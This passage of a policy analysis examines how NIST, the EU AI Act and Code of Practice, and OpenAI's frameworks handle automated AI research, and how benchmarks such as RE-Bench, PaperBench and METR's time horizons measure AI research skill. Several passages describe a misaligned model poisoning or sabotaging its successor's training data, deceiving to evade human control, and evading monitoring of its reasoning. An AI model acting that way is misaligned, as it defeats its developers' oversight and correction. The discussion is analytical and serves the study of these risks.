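The profile's intended readers may also help to explain the omission. Few organisations train frontier models, and most others could do little about the pace of AI research. Much of NIST's advice covers ordinary business matters such as contracts, terms of service and supplier vetting.

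But NIST also had advanced developers in mind. It suggests that, before building "highly capable models", organisations should plan regular tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment of any system that poses an unacceptable risk. Both ideas resemble parts of the companies' frontier safety frameworks, and NIST could have suggested similar tests for the ability to do AI research.

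Another possible reason is that NIST's general framework concerns harm to individuals, organisations and society, and automated AI research causes such harm only indirectly. The risk could still fit in the profile, though awkwardly. NIST explicitly allows for risks that extend beyond any single system or organisation, and the profile already covers poor vetting of a supplier's data, which also causes harm only indirectly.

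The public working group that NIST consulted on the profile also concentrated on a narrow set of topics: governance, the origins of digital content, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. NIST says this is why its suggested actions mostly address those topics, but it does not give the group's focus as a reason for leaving out any risk.

Of these explanations, only the evidence rule comes from NIST. The others are plausible, but the profile contains exceptions to each of them.

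### Do any of the twelve risks cover part of it?

Human-AI configuration is the NIST category closest to the worry that people will lose oversight of AI research. NIST warns that people may rely too heavily on AI or overrate its work, a tendency called automation bias. For example, an engineer might approve an AI system's code after a quick glance. But automated research could also overwhelm a reviewer who distrusts every line. If AI replaces the researchers altogether, there may be no person left whose judgement could be biased.

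NIST's information security category includes protecting a model's weights, code and training data. This covers part of the danger from theft, but unlike Google, NIST doesn't single out models that a thief could use to build better ones.

The same entry covers data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a training dataset to change how a model behaves. A misaligned model could poison its successor's training data in the same way. But the developer would have given the model access to that data as part of its job, so defences against intruders might not stop it. A developer could reasonably extend NIST's advice to this case, but would also need controls to monitor its own AI systems.

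Value chain and component integration covers faults that enter an AI system through datasets, existing models or software that nobody has properly checked. NIST mentions data that people failed to clean because generative AI had automated more of the work. Similar problems could arise if a company's model wrote the code and training data for its next model, since people might struggle to trace a fault to its source. But NIST defines this risk in terms of third-party components, which excludes a company's own model.

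NIST's entry on harmful bias and homogenisation also overlaps with this risk. It covers "model collapse", which can happen when developers train a model on too much AI-generated data. Less common kinds of data disappear from the new model's output, which becomes more uniform and less reliable. NIST thus recognises that one generation of models can damage the next, but the damage it describes is a loss of quality. The main worry about automated research is that each generation will be much more capable than the last.

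A developer that followed all this advice could reduce the risks of theft, sabotage and careless review. But these entries contain no advice on what to do if its AI systems carried out secure, accurate research too quickly for governments to respond in time.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 didn't name automated AI research either. Under its definition, a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and be useful in many settings. NIST quotes these technical features in the profile. The model also had to be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health.

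The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The third example would cover a model that secretly sabotaged its successor, but not one that openly accelerated research. The list was not exhaustive, so the government could have argued that skill at AI research was itself a serious threat to security.

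Developers of these models had to report to the government their training plans, their protections for the weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the order required those results to include any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication was the closest of these to AI research, and OpenAI's framework at the time put both in the same category.

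President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended these reporting duties. The government therefore lost a source of information about models still in training, when much of the risk from automated AI research arises. The revocation had little effect on the profile, because NIST had already finished it and it was voluntary. In January 2025 NIST still credited the order on its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page. By June 2026 it had removed the credit but still listed the July 2024 profile.

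### What NIST has done since

NIST is revising the general framework, but the changes the White House has requested would not add automated AI research. According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The same changes to the generative AI profile would affect its entries on information integrity, environmental damage and bias. NIST has also begun a profile for AI in critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026. It has not announced a new version of the generative AI profile in its news items up to 5 December 2026.

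NIST's priorities have also changed. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST later dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations, FedScoop reported. In March 2026 NIST listed five focus areas for the centre: the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Work on protecting American AI could make it harder to steal a model that automates research, and work on competition with China could help the government notice if China gained a sudden lead.

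The centre was renamed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required agencies to use the term "super intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its *Super intelligence* page, NIST applies the term to existing technology, including the tools its own scientists use to run experiments, so the new name doesn't mean that the centre has turned to recursive self-improvement.

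NIST says that national security evaluations by the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This resembles the profile's evidence rule, and AI research is again not among the examples. CAISSI could still study AI research, because it is also tasked with assessing the abilities of American and foreign systems. But it tests developers' models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on their cooperation.

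Two documents from late 2026 come closer to the subject. In October, NIST joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). These ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover incidents in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The advice includes monitoring agents, protecting the monitors, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment before work resumes.

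An agent that tampered with its successor's training against company policy would fit that definition of an incident. The practices therefore address sabotage more directly than the 2024 profile does. Faster research would not count as an incident if the agents were doing what the company asked.

On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring uplift ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without AI. Researchers often use them to measure how much AI helps with dangerous biology, but they can also measure how much it helps with AI research. Better methods could strengthen the evidence on automated AI research, though the guide wouldn't by itself change the profile's list of risks.

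The UK government has addressed the subject more directly. On 30 November its AI Security Institute (AISI) published a *Technical primer* on how developers use AI to build AI. The institute warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure new abilities and develop safeguards, and discusses what evidence governments need to track that progress.

### Does the evidence rule still justify the omission?

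The rule explains why NIST left automated AI research out in 2024, but it would be a weak reason to leave the topic out of a new edition. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that leading companies had begun using their own systems to speed up research and development. By November, according to AISI, AI agents were fixing research infrastructure and running experiments, and in some projects AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas. METR had also measured the pace of progress at Anthropic and found that it had roughly doubled.

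This evidence shows that AI is doing more of the research and that progress at one company has accelerated. It doesn't show that the acceleration has caused a catastrophe or soon will. But NIST didn't require such proof for biological weapons, which it included even though the studies it cited had found little added danger. By the same standard, AI that speeds up AI research would now qualify for the profile. The rule could still exclude full recursive self-improvement as a speculative risk of future systems.

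## Why is it not a separate risk on the EU list?

In November 2024, the experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI listed automated AI research as a separate systemic risk. Five weeks later, they moved it under a broader heading about losing oversight of AI. In the final Code, from July 2025, it is a capability that companies must consider when they look for risks, and part of it also falls under "loss of control". The drafters gave no reason for this particular change.

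### What the AI Act counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to companies whose models could pose systemic risk. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a model meets the Act's threshold if its training took 10²⁵ basic calculations. Under Article 55, these companies must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. This matters for automated AI research because much of the danger arises before release.

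Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build on, distribute and use a model.

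Automated AI research clearly depends on the most advanced models. Its harms also fit this definition more easily than NIST's rule, because they need only be "reasonably foreseeable", whereas NIST wanted existing evidence. It is less clear that the harms would spread through the value chain, because a developer that uses a model to speed up its own research might never pass that model on to anyone. The effects arguably spread through the better models the company later sells, but the definition doesn't settle whether that counts.

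Recital 110 of the Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models as an example of systemic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to naming automated AI research, though recitals help courts interpret an EU law and don't create duties. The example would cover a model that trains its successor. But a model could also greatly speed up research by writing code or choosing experiments, without training anything, and the recital doesn't mention the pace of progress.

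### Where the subject appears in the Code

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four "specified" risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

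The EU list defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it gives include self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A model that designed its own successors and resisted correction would clearly come under this heading.

An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, which are factors that might give rise to a risk alone or in combination. They include 14 model capabilities, such as the ability "to automate AI research and development" and the ability to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the environment in which the model runs.

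Other rules in the Code cover some of the ways automated research could cause harm. Signatories must protect their models against insider threats, including from AI models themselves. One measure is to check training data for signs of tampering, which a misaligned model might use to influence its successor. Signatories must also protect model weights from theft. When they look for risks beyond the four, they must draw on a list of examples that includes "concentration of power", so they have to consider the danger that one company gains a sudden lead.

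None of the four headings covers rapid progress that stays under human control. Suppose AI systems do most of a company's research and its models improve twice as fast as before, but people still choose the projects and can stop the work. Nobody has lost the ability to direct a model or shut it down, and the systems aren't creating new models autonomously. Governments might still have too little time to prepare for what the next models can do. Anthropic designed its acceleration test for this kind of change, but under the Code a company would have to identify the risk itself.

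### How the entry changed between drafts

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The drafters therefore saw automated research as different from loss of control. They worried that faster development could lead to "unpredictable developments" in the most capable models.

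The next version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), combined the two entries under a new heading, "loss of human oversight", where it still mentioned automated AI research by name. It also added automated AI research to its list of capabilities.

| Version | Where automated AI research appears | Does the listed risk mention faster progress? |
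|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | As one of six systemic risks | Yes, it could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | As an example under "loss of human oversight", one of five systemic risks, and as a capability | Yes, it could "greatly accelerate" AI research |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | As a capability, while AI that autonomously creates or improves AI is a possible cause of loss of control | No |

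Removing any reference to speed probably mattered more than the merger. Under the December wording, a signatory would arguably have had to assess any model that could greatly accelerate research, even if people still directed the work. The final definition of loss of control refers only to AI that creates or improves other AI "autonomously". The drafters kept the underlying capability on the list of sources, where it creates much weaker duties.

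### Why did the drafters move it?

The drafters' only relevant explanation is general. In a note on the changes to the second draft, they said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although companies should consider them when analysing risks. This fits automated AI research well, because that term describes something a model can do and leaves open what harm would follow. But the note doesn't mention automated AI research, so this reason for the move is an inference.

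Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, had made a similar argument in *EU AI Act* (2024), a week before the second draft appeared. It objected that the entry on AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard", and was at best a risk factor for other risks. Hugging Face may have influenced the drafters' note, but the resemblance doesn't show that it did. The drafters received 354 responses to the first draft, and the AI Office's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), said answers would be kept confidential. Other respondents may have made the same argument, or argued for keeping the entry.

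Hugging Face complained more broadly that the list favoured remote dangers that large developers had already chosen to study. It wanted more attention to harm from careless use of AI on a huge scale, such as a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It argued that small developers depend on shared research and can't do much about risks that lack a scientific consensus. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, likewise accused the drafters of putting theoretical safety risks ahead of documented harms. It asked them to broaden the entry on discrimination and add invasions of privacy and AI-generated sexual abuse material.

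General scepticism about speculative risks doesn't explain the outcome very well. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had removed discrimination from the main list and kept loss of control. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called loss of control, as defined in that draft, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and suggested moving it to a secondary list, at least until the next review. The drafters still made it one of the four risks on the final list. They mention discrimination and privacy in the final Code only as examples for companies to consider when they look for other risks.

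The selection criteria in the second draft may also help explain the omission. The drafters favoured risks that could develop quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. Automated AI research fits all of these. They also wanted risks that major international frameworks recognised and that a company could assess at the level of its own models. Automated AI research met these criteria less clearly in late 2024, because developers could test how well a model did research tasks but had little experience measuring how much it sped up their work.

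However, the criteria would have allowed a separate entry. They required only that someone had shown how to assess "aspects of the risk", and OpenAI and Anthropic had already set thresholds for AI research by then. Loss of control, which is on the list, was no easier to measure.

The drafters most likely thought the two risks overlapped and preferred to organise the list by outcome. Organising by outcome is reasonable for cyber offence and weapons, where the outcome is an attack. It works less well for loss of control, which, like automated research, causes harm only through what happens next. In the second draft, the drafters wrote that losing oversight could lead to other systemic risks, and the same is true of research that moves too fast.

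### What companies must do in each case

A signatory's duties depend on whether something is a specified risk, another systemic risk the signatory has identified, or only a source of risk.

| Duty | Specified risk | Other systemic risk the company identifies | Capability listed as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Always treat it as a systemic risk | Follow a set process to find such risks | Consider it during that process |
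| Analysis | Write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be | The same | Nothing separate |
| Limits | Set measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached | Set such tiers, or use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable | Nothing separate |
| Forecasts | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | The same, if the company has set tiers | Nothing separate |

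Companies must also decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it isn't, they must reduce it before they go on developing, selling or using the model. The same rules apply to specified risks and to those a company identifies itself. A capability on the list of sources can stop a project only if the company connects it to a systemic risk.

The company therefore has the most freedom in deciding whether faster AI research is a systemic risk at all. Samwald and colleagues give several reasons to decide that it is. They list six features that contribute to systemic risk, and automated AI research has at least four of them: it becomes more dangerous as models improve, can outpace safeguards, can trigger other risks, and may be hard to reverse. They also invoke the precautionary principle, that incomplete scientific evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious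 risk. Signatories accept that they should consider where AI research and development is heading, so they would struggle to dismiss the risk merely because it lies in the future.

A company could still reach the opposite conclusion, for example by arguing that any harm would come through cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, all of which it already assesses. That argument would be convincing if the company's safeguards in those areas could keep up. But a company can judge each new model safe enough and still produce new models faster than society can adapt to them.

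Whatever a signatory decides, it must send a report describing how it looked for risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must cover how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Regulators should therefore learn something about automated AI research even if no company lists it as a risk.

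The timing limits their usefulness. A company owes the AI Office this report before it puts a model on the market, but by then it may have been using the model for research for months. The drafters partly address this by requiring lighter tests throughout development. Signatories must also reassess their whole framework if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. The drafters give the example of a material change in how a company develops models that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most of the research to AI could be such a change.

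The public will learn less than the AI Office. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, so a company's reasons for leaving automated AI research off its list might never become public.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, so in principle the Office could challenge a signatory that ignored an obvious systemic risk other than the four the Code specifies.

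### How OpenAI applies the list

One signatory, OpenAI, adopts the four EU risks as its categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and places self-improvement under loss of control. The document publicly summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code and also covers the company's duties under California law.

OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for every specified risk, so OpenAI's approach appears to fall short, unless the full version it must give the AI Office contains more. This gap suggests that listing automated AI research separately wouldn't by itself guarantee a clear threshold.

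The tiers for loss of control combine general ability with the ability to deceive:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably complete complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it |
| 2 | Roughly match a human expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
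| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring can't rule out that it has escaped human control |

None of the tiers mentions AI research or the pace of progress, even though OpenAI names self-improvement as a cause of loss of control. OpenAI writes that the tiers remain exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which implies it has a more settled way of judging those risks. It presumably means the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't explain how they correspond to these three tiers.

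The difference could affect how OpenAI rates a model. A model that could do the work of an excellent AI researcher but could not evade monitoring could easily reach High in the Preparedness Framework. Yet it might not get past Tier 1 for loss of control, because Tier 2 appears to require both expert ability and reliable evasion. For the top tiers in cyber offence and weapons, by contrast, OpenAI explicitly says that either of two abilities is enough.

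OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a similar effect. The Frontier Governance Framework covers, among other things, risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, so the newer definition should cover smaller disasters. But a gradual loss of time to prepare for new capabilities is hard to describe as a single incident.

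The biggest omission is unreleased models. OpenAI applies the risk processes in the Frontier Governance Framework to these models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An unreleased model that tripled the pace of research without getting around oversight would appear to fall outside those processes. OpenAI would still have to assess it under its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. For this part of the risk, the public seems to depend on a policy that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

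## What do tests of AI research skill measure?

Tests of AI research skill mostly measure how well a model completes self-contained tasks with a clear score, such as making a training script run faster. By 2026 the best models scored so high on many tests from 2024 and 2025 that those tests could no longer measure how capable the models were. METR and others have added tasks that depend more on judgement. Models do worse on these tasks, but there are too few of the tasks to measure how fast models are improving.

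### MLE-bench

OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024 to test machine learning engineering. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. An AI agent gets the instructions and the data, and usually has 24 hours and one graphics processor to train a model and submit its predictions.

The test software scores the predictions and works out where the agent would have placed on the contest's original leaderboard. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze medal. An agent's overall score is the percentage of contests in which it wins a medal of any colour. The agent is therefore compared with everyone who entered, from professionals to beginners. Entrants in the older contests lacked techniques that are standard today, which makes those medals easier for a modern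 model to win.

In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the contests. By February 2026, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 64%. This is a large gain in a narrow skill. In these contests, someone else has already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to measure success.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, has seven research engineering tasks, such as writing faster code for a graphics processor. The tasks have no single right answer, so people and AI agents can keep improving their solutions until time runs out. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

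One task starts with a script that takes about 300 seconds to fine-tune a small language model. The agent has to make the script faster without changing what it does. METR's own reference solution takes about 94 seconds. The starting script scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and a script that takes t seconds scores

ln(300 ÷ t) ÷ ln(300 ÷ 94)

| Running time | Score |
|---|---|
| 300 seconds (starting script) | 0 |
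| 168 seconds | 0.5 |
| 94 seconds (reference solution) | 1 |
| 47 seconds | 1.6 |

Because the score is logarithmic, it depends on the proportion of time saved. Cutting 30 seconds from the starting script's time adds only 0.09 to the score, while cutting 30 seconds from the reference solution's time adds 0.33. Across all seven tasks, 82% of the experts' attempts made some progress, but only 24% scored 1 or higher, which means they matched or beat the reference solution.

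In the 2024 study, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts narrowly outscored the best agents. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents.

The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, while the experts needed time to understand the code. The experts then learned from their failed experiments and kept improving. The agents often got stuck, and extra time helped them mainly by allowing more new attempts, since METR counted only the best one.

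AI models' average scores have since passed that of the reference solutions. Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced the 47-second script in the table. RE-Bench can still rank models because its scores have no fixed maximum, but it can't show how those models compare with experts on longer or harder work.

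### PaperBench

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agent has to write its own code without using the original authors' code, and its code has to run and reproduce the main results.

OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements, grouped by experiment and weighted by importance. Suppose one experiment is worth half of a paper's marks and has four equally important requirements. Meeting three of them earns an agent 37.5% of the paper's marks. A language model grades the attempts, because people would need many hours for each one.

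Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the main comparison, with 21.0%. OpenAI also asked machine learning PhD students and graduates to replicate a few of the papers. On three papers, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. The AI was ahead at first, as in RE-Bench, but the people overtook it after about a day.

Replicating a paper is closer to real research than entering a Kaggle contest, because the agent has to turn a written description into working experiments. But the paper already provides the idea and evidence that it works, so an agent could score 100% without being able to tell a promising idea from a bad one.

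### The companies' private tests

Private tests are less likely to appear in a model's training data, and companies can base them on their own work. OpenAI tests whether models can reproduce code changes that its employees made. It also tests them on 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the relevant code and records and has to find the cause of each problem. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 2%.

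In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model tries to speed up a script that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the script four times as fast. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 made it more than 16 times as fast.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Low scores had allowed Anthropic to argue that a model was well short of a threshold. High scores on short tasks didn't show that a model had reached the threshold, so the company had to rely more on other evidence, such as staff surveys.

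### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. The measure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which combined RE-Bench with a set of software tasks called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It usually pays contractors to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. The AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as human time rises:

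p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. If t equals h, then p is one half. METR (2026) rearranges the formula to find the horizon at any success rate:

h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the 2025 paper, it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of only about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows that a model with a ten-hour horizon is far from reliable enough to be left alone with ten hours of work.

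A model may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The contractors are new to each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well.

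### Why long horizons are so uncertain

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. By early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The interval is wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the tasks that the estimate depended on a handful of long ones. If a sample left out several that the model had failed, the curve crossed 50% at a much longer task length. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a test suite needs tasks that models fail.

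METR expanded its test suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated within weeks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare. To time two specialists on each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would need 4,000 hours of labor, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If METR estimates the times instead, it avoids most of this work but introduces another source of error.

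The human times are uncertain even for tasks that people have completed. METR's usual method leaves out failed attempts and treats the average time of the successful ones as exact. An outside analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

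The estimated growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, but the horizon's doubling time stays the same. The doubling time does change if the error grows with the length of the task. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best contractors, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

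The same proportional increase in human time may also add more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looks, while recent growth represents larger gains in ability.

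### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to these problems with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on a new set of tasks relevant to AI research. Some of the tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. METR wanted to know whether gains on work a computer can check carry over to work that requires judgement.

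On work that a computer can check, the length of tasks that AI models can complete has kept growing rapidly. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model to reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

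The results on judgement were weaker. In one task, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

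Models are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models' work a year earlier. But the staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently reach METR's bar without being ready for real research.

The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update mentions the difficulty of measurement. For the longer tasks, METR relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take. Any error in those estimates carries over directly to the horizon, and the outside checks suggest that the errors could be large. The trend is more reliable than the one-week figure, but only if METR hasn't overestimated the times for the longest tasks by more than those for the shorter ones.

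An expert has to read each answer to METR's judgement tasks, so METR can't just run more attempts and count the successes. Experts may also disagree about which answers are good. METR has only a few such tasks, so progress on one is weak evidence about judgement in general. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, called this kind of work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects the trends to remain difficult to establish.

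METR's separate tests of Anthropic's models show the same contrast. In the June test, Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

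METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Claude Mythos 5.2 then did so well on the training contest that METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on work with a checkable result. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

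### How do the scores compare with real research?

OpenAI's agents do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

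The failures at coding suggest that AI's performance depends on more than whether a computer can check the work. Engineers can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, but a change may also have to fit a large existing system, with requirements that nobody has written down. METR's tasks leave out most of this difficulty because they come with complete instructions and don't depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a company's code.

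Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference undermines forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Naam estimated the horizons of the companies' models from a general capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements. The human times may not be comparable either. In the 2025 paper, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experienced staff would take, the same work would count as a much shorter task than in METR's suite.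 That could explain much of the difference.

Even so, a company that wants to replace its own researchers has to compare AI with people who know its systems, and a horizon based on newcomers overstates AI's ability in that comparison. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. A fixed difference in how people time the tasks can't explain the slower growth.

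### What the tests leave out

In almost all of these tests, someone else decides what the agent works on, so high scores are little evidence that it can choose research problems well. Anthropic counts this skill among AI's weakest points. In real research, it can take months to find out whether a choice was right. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing how well an agent chooses problems, but METR still supplies the goal.

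Real research also produces results that are hard to interpret. A new training method might raise one score but lower another, and the gain might not repeat. The researcher has to decide whether the gain is real and worth another experiment. METR found in a 2025 paper that agents did worse on "messier" tasks with features like these. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automated checks. For example, METR found that project maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

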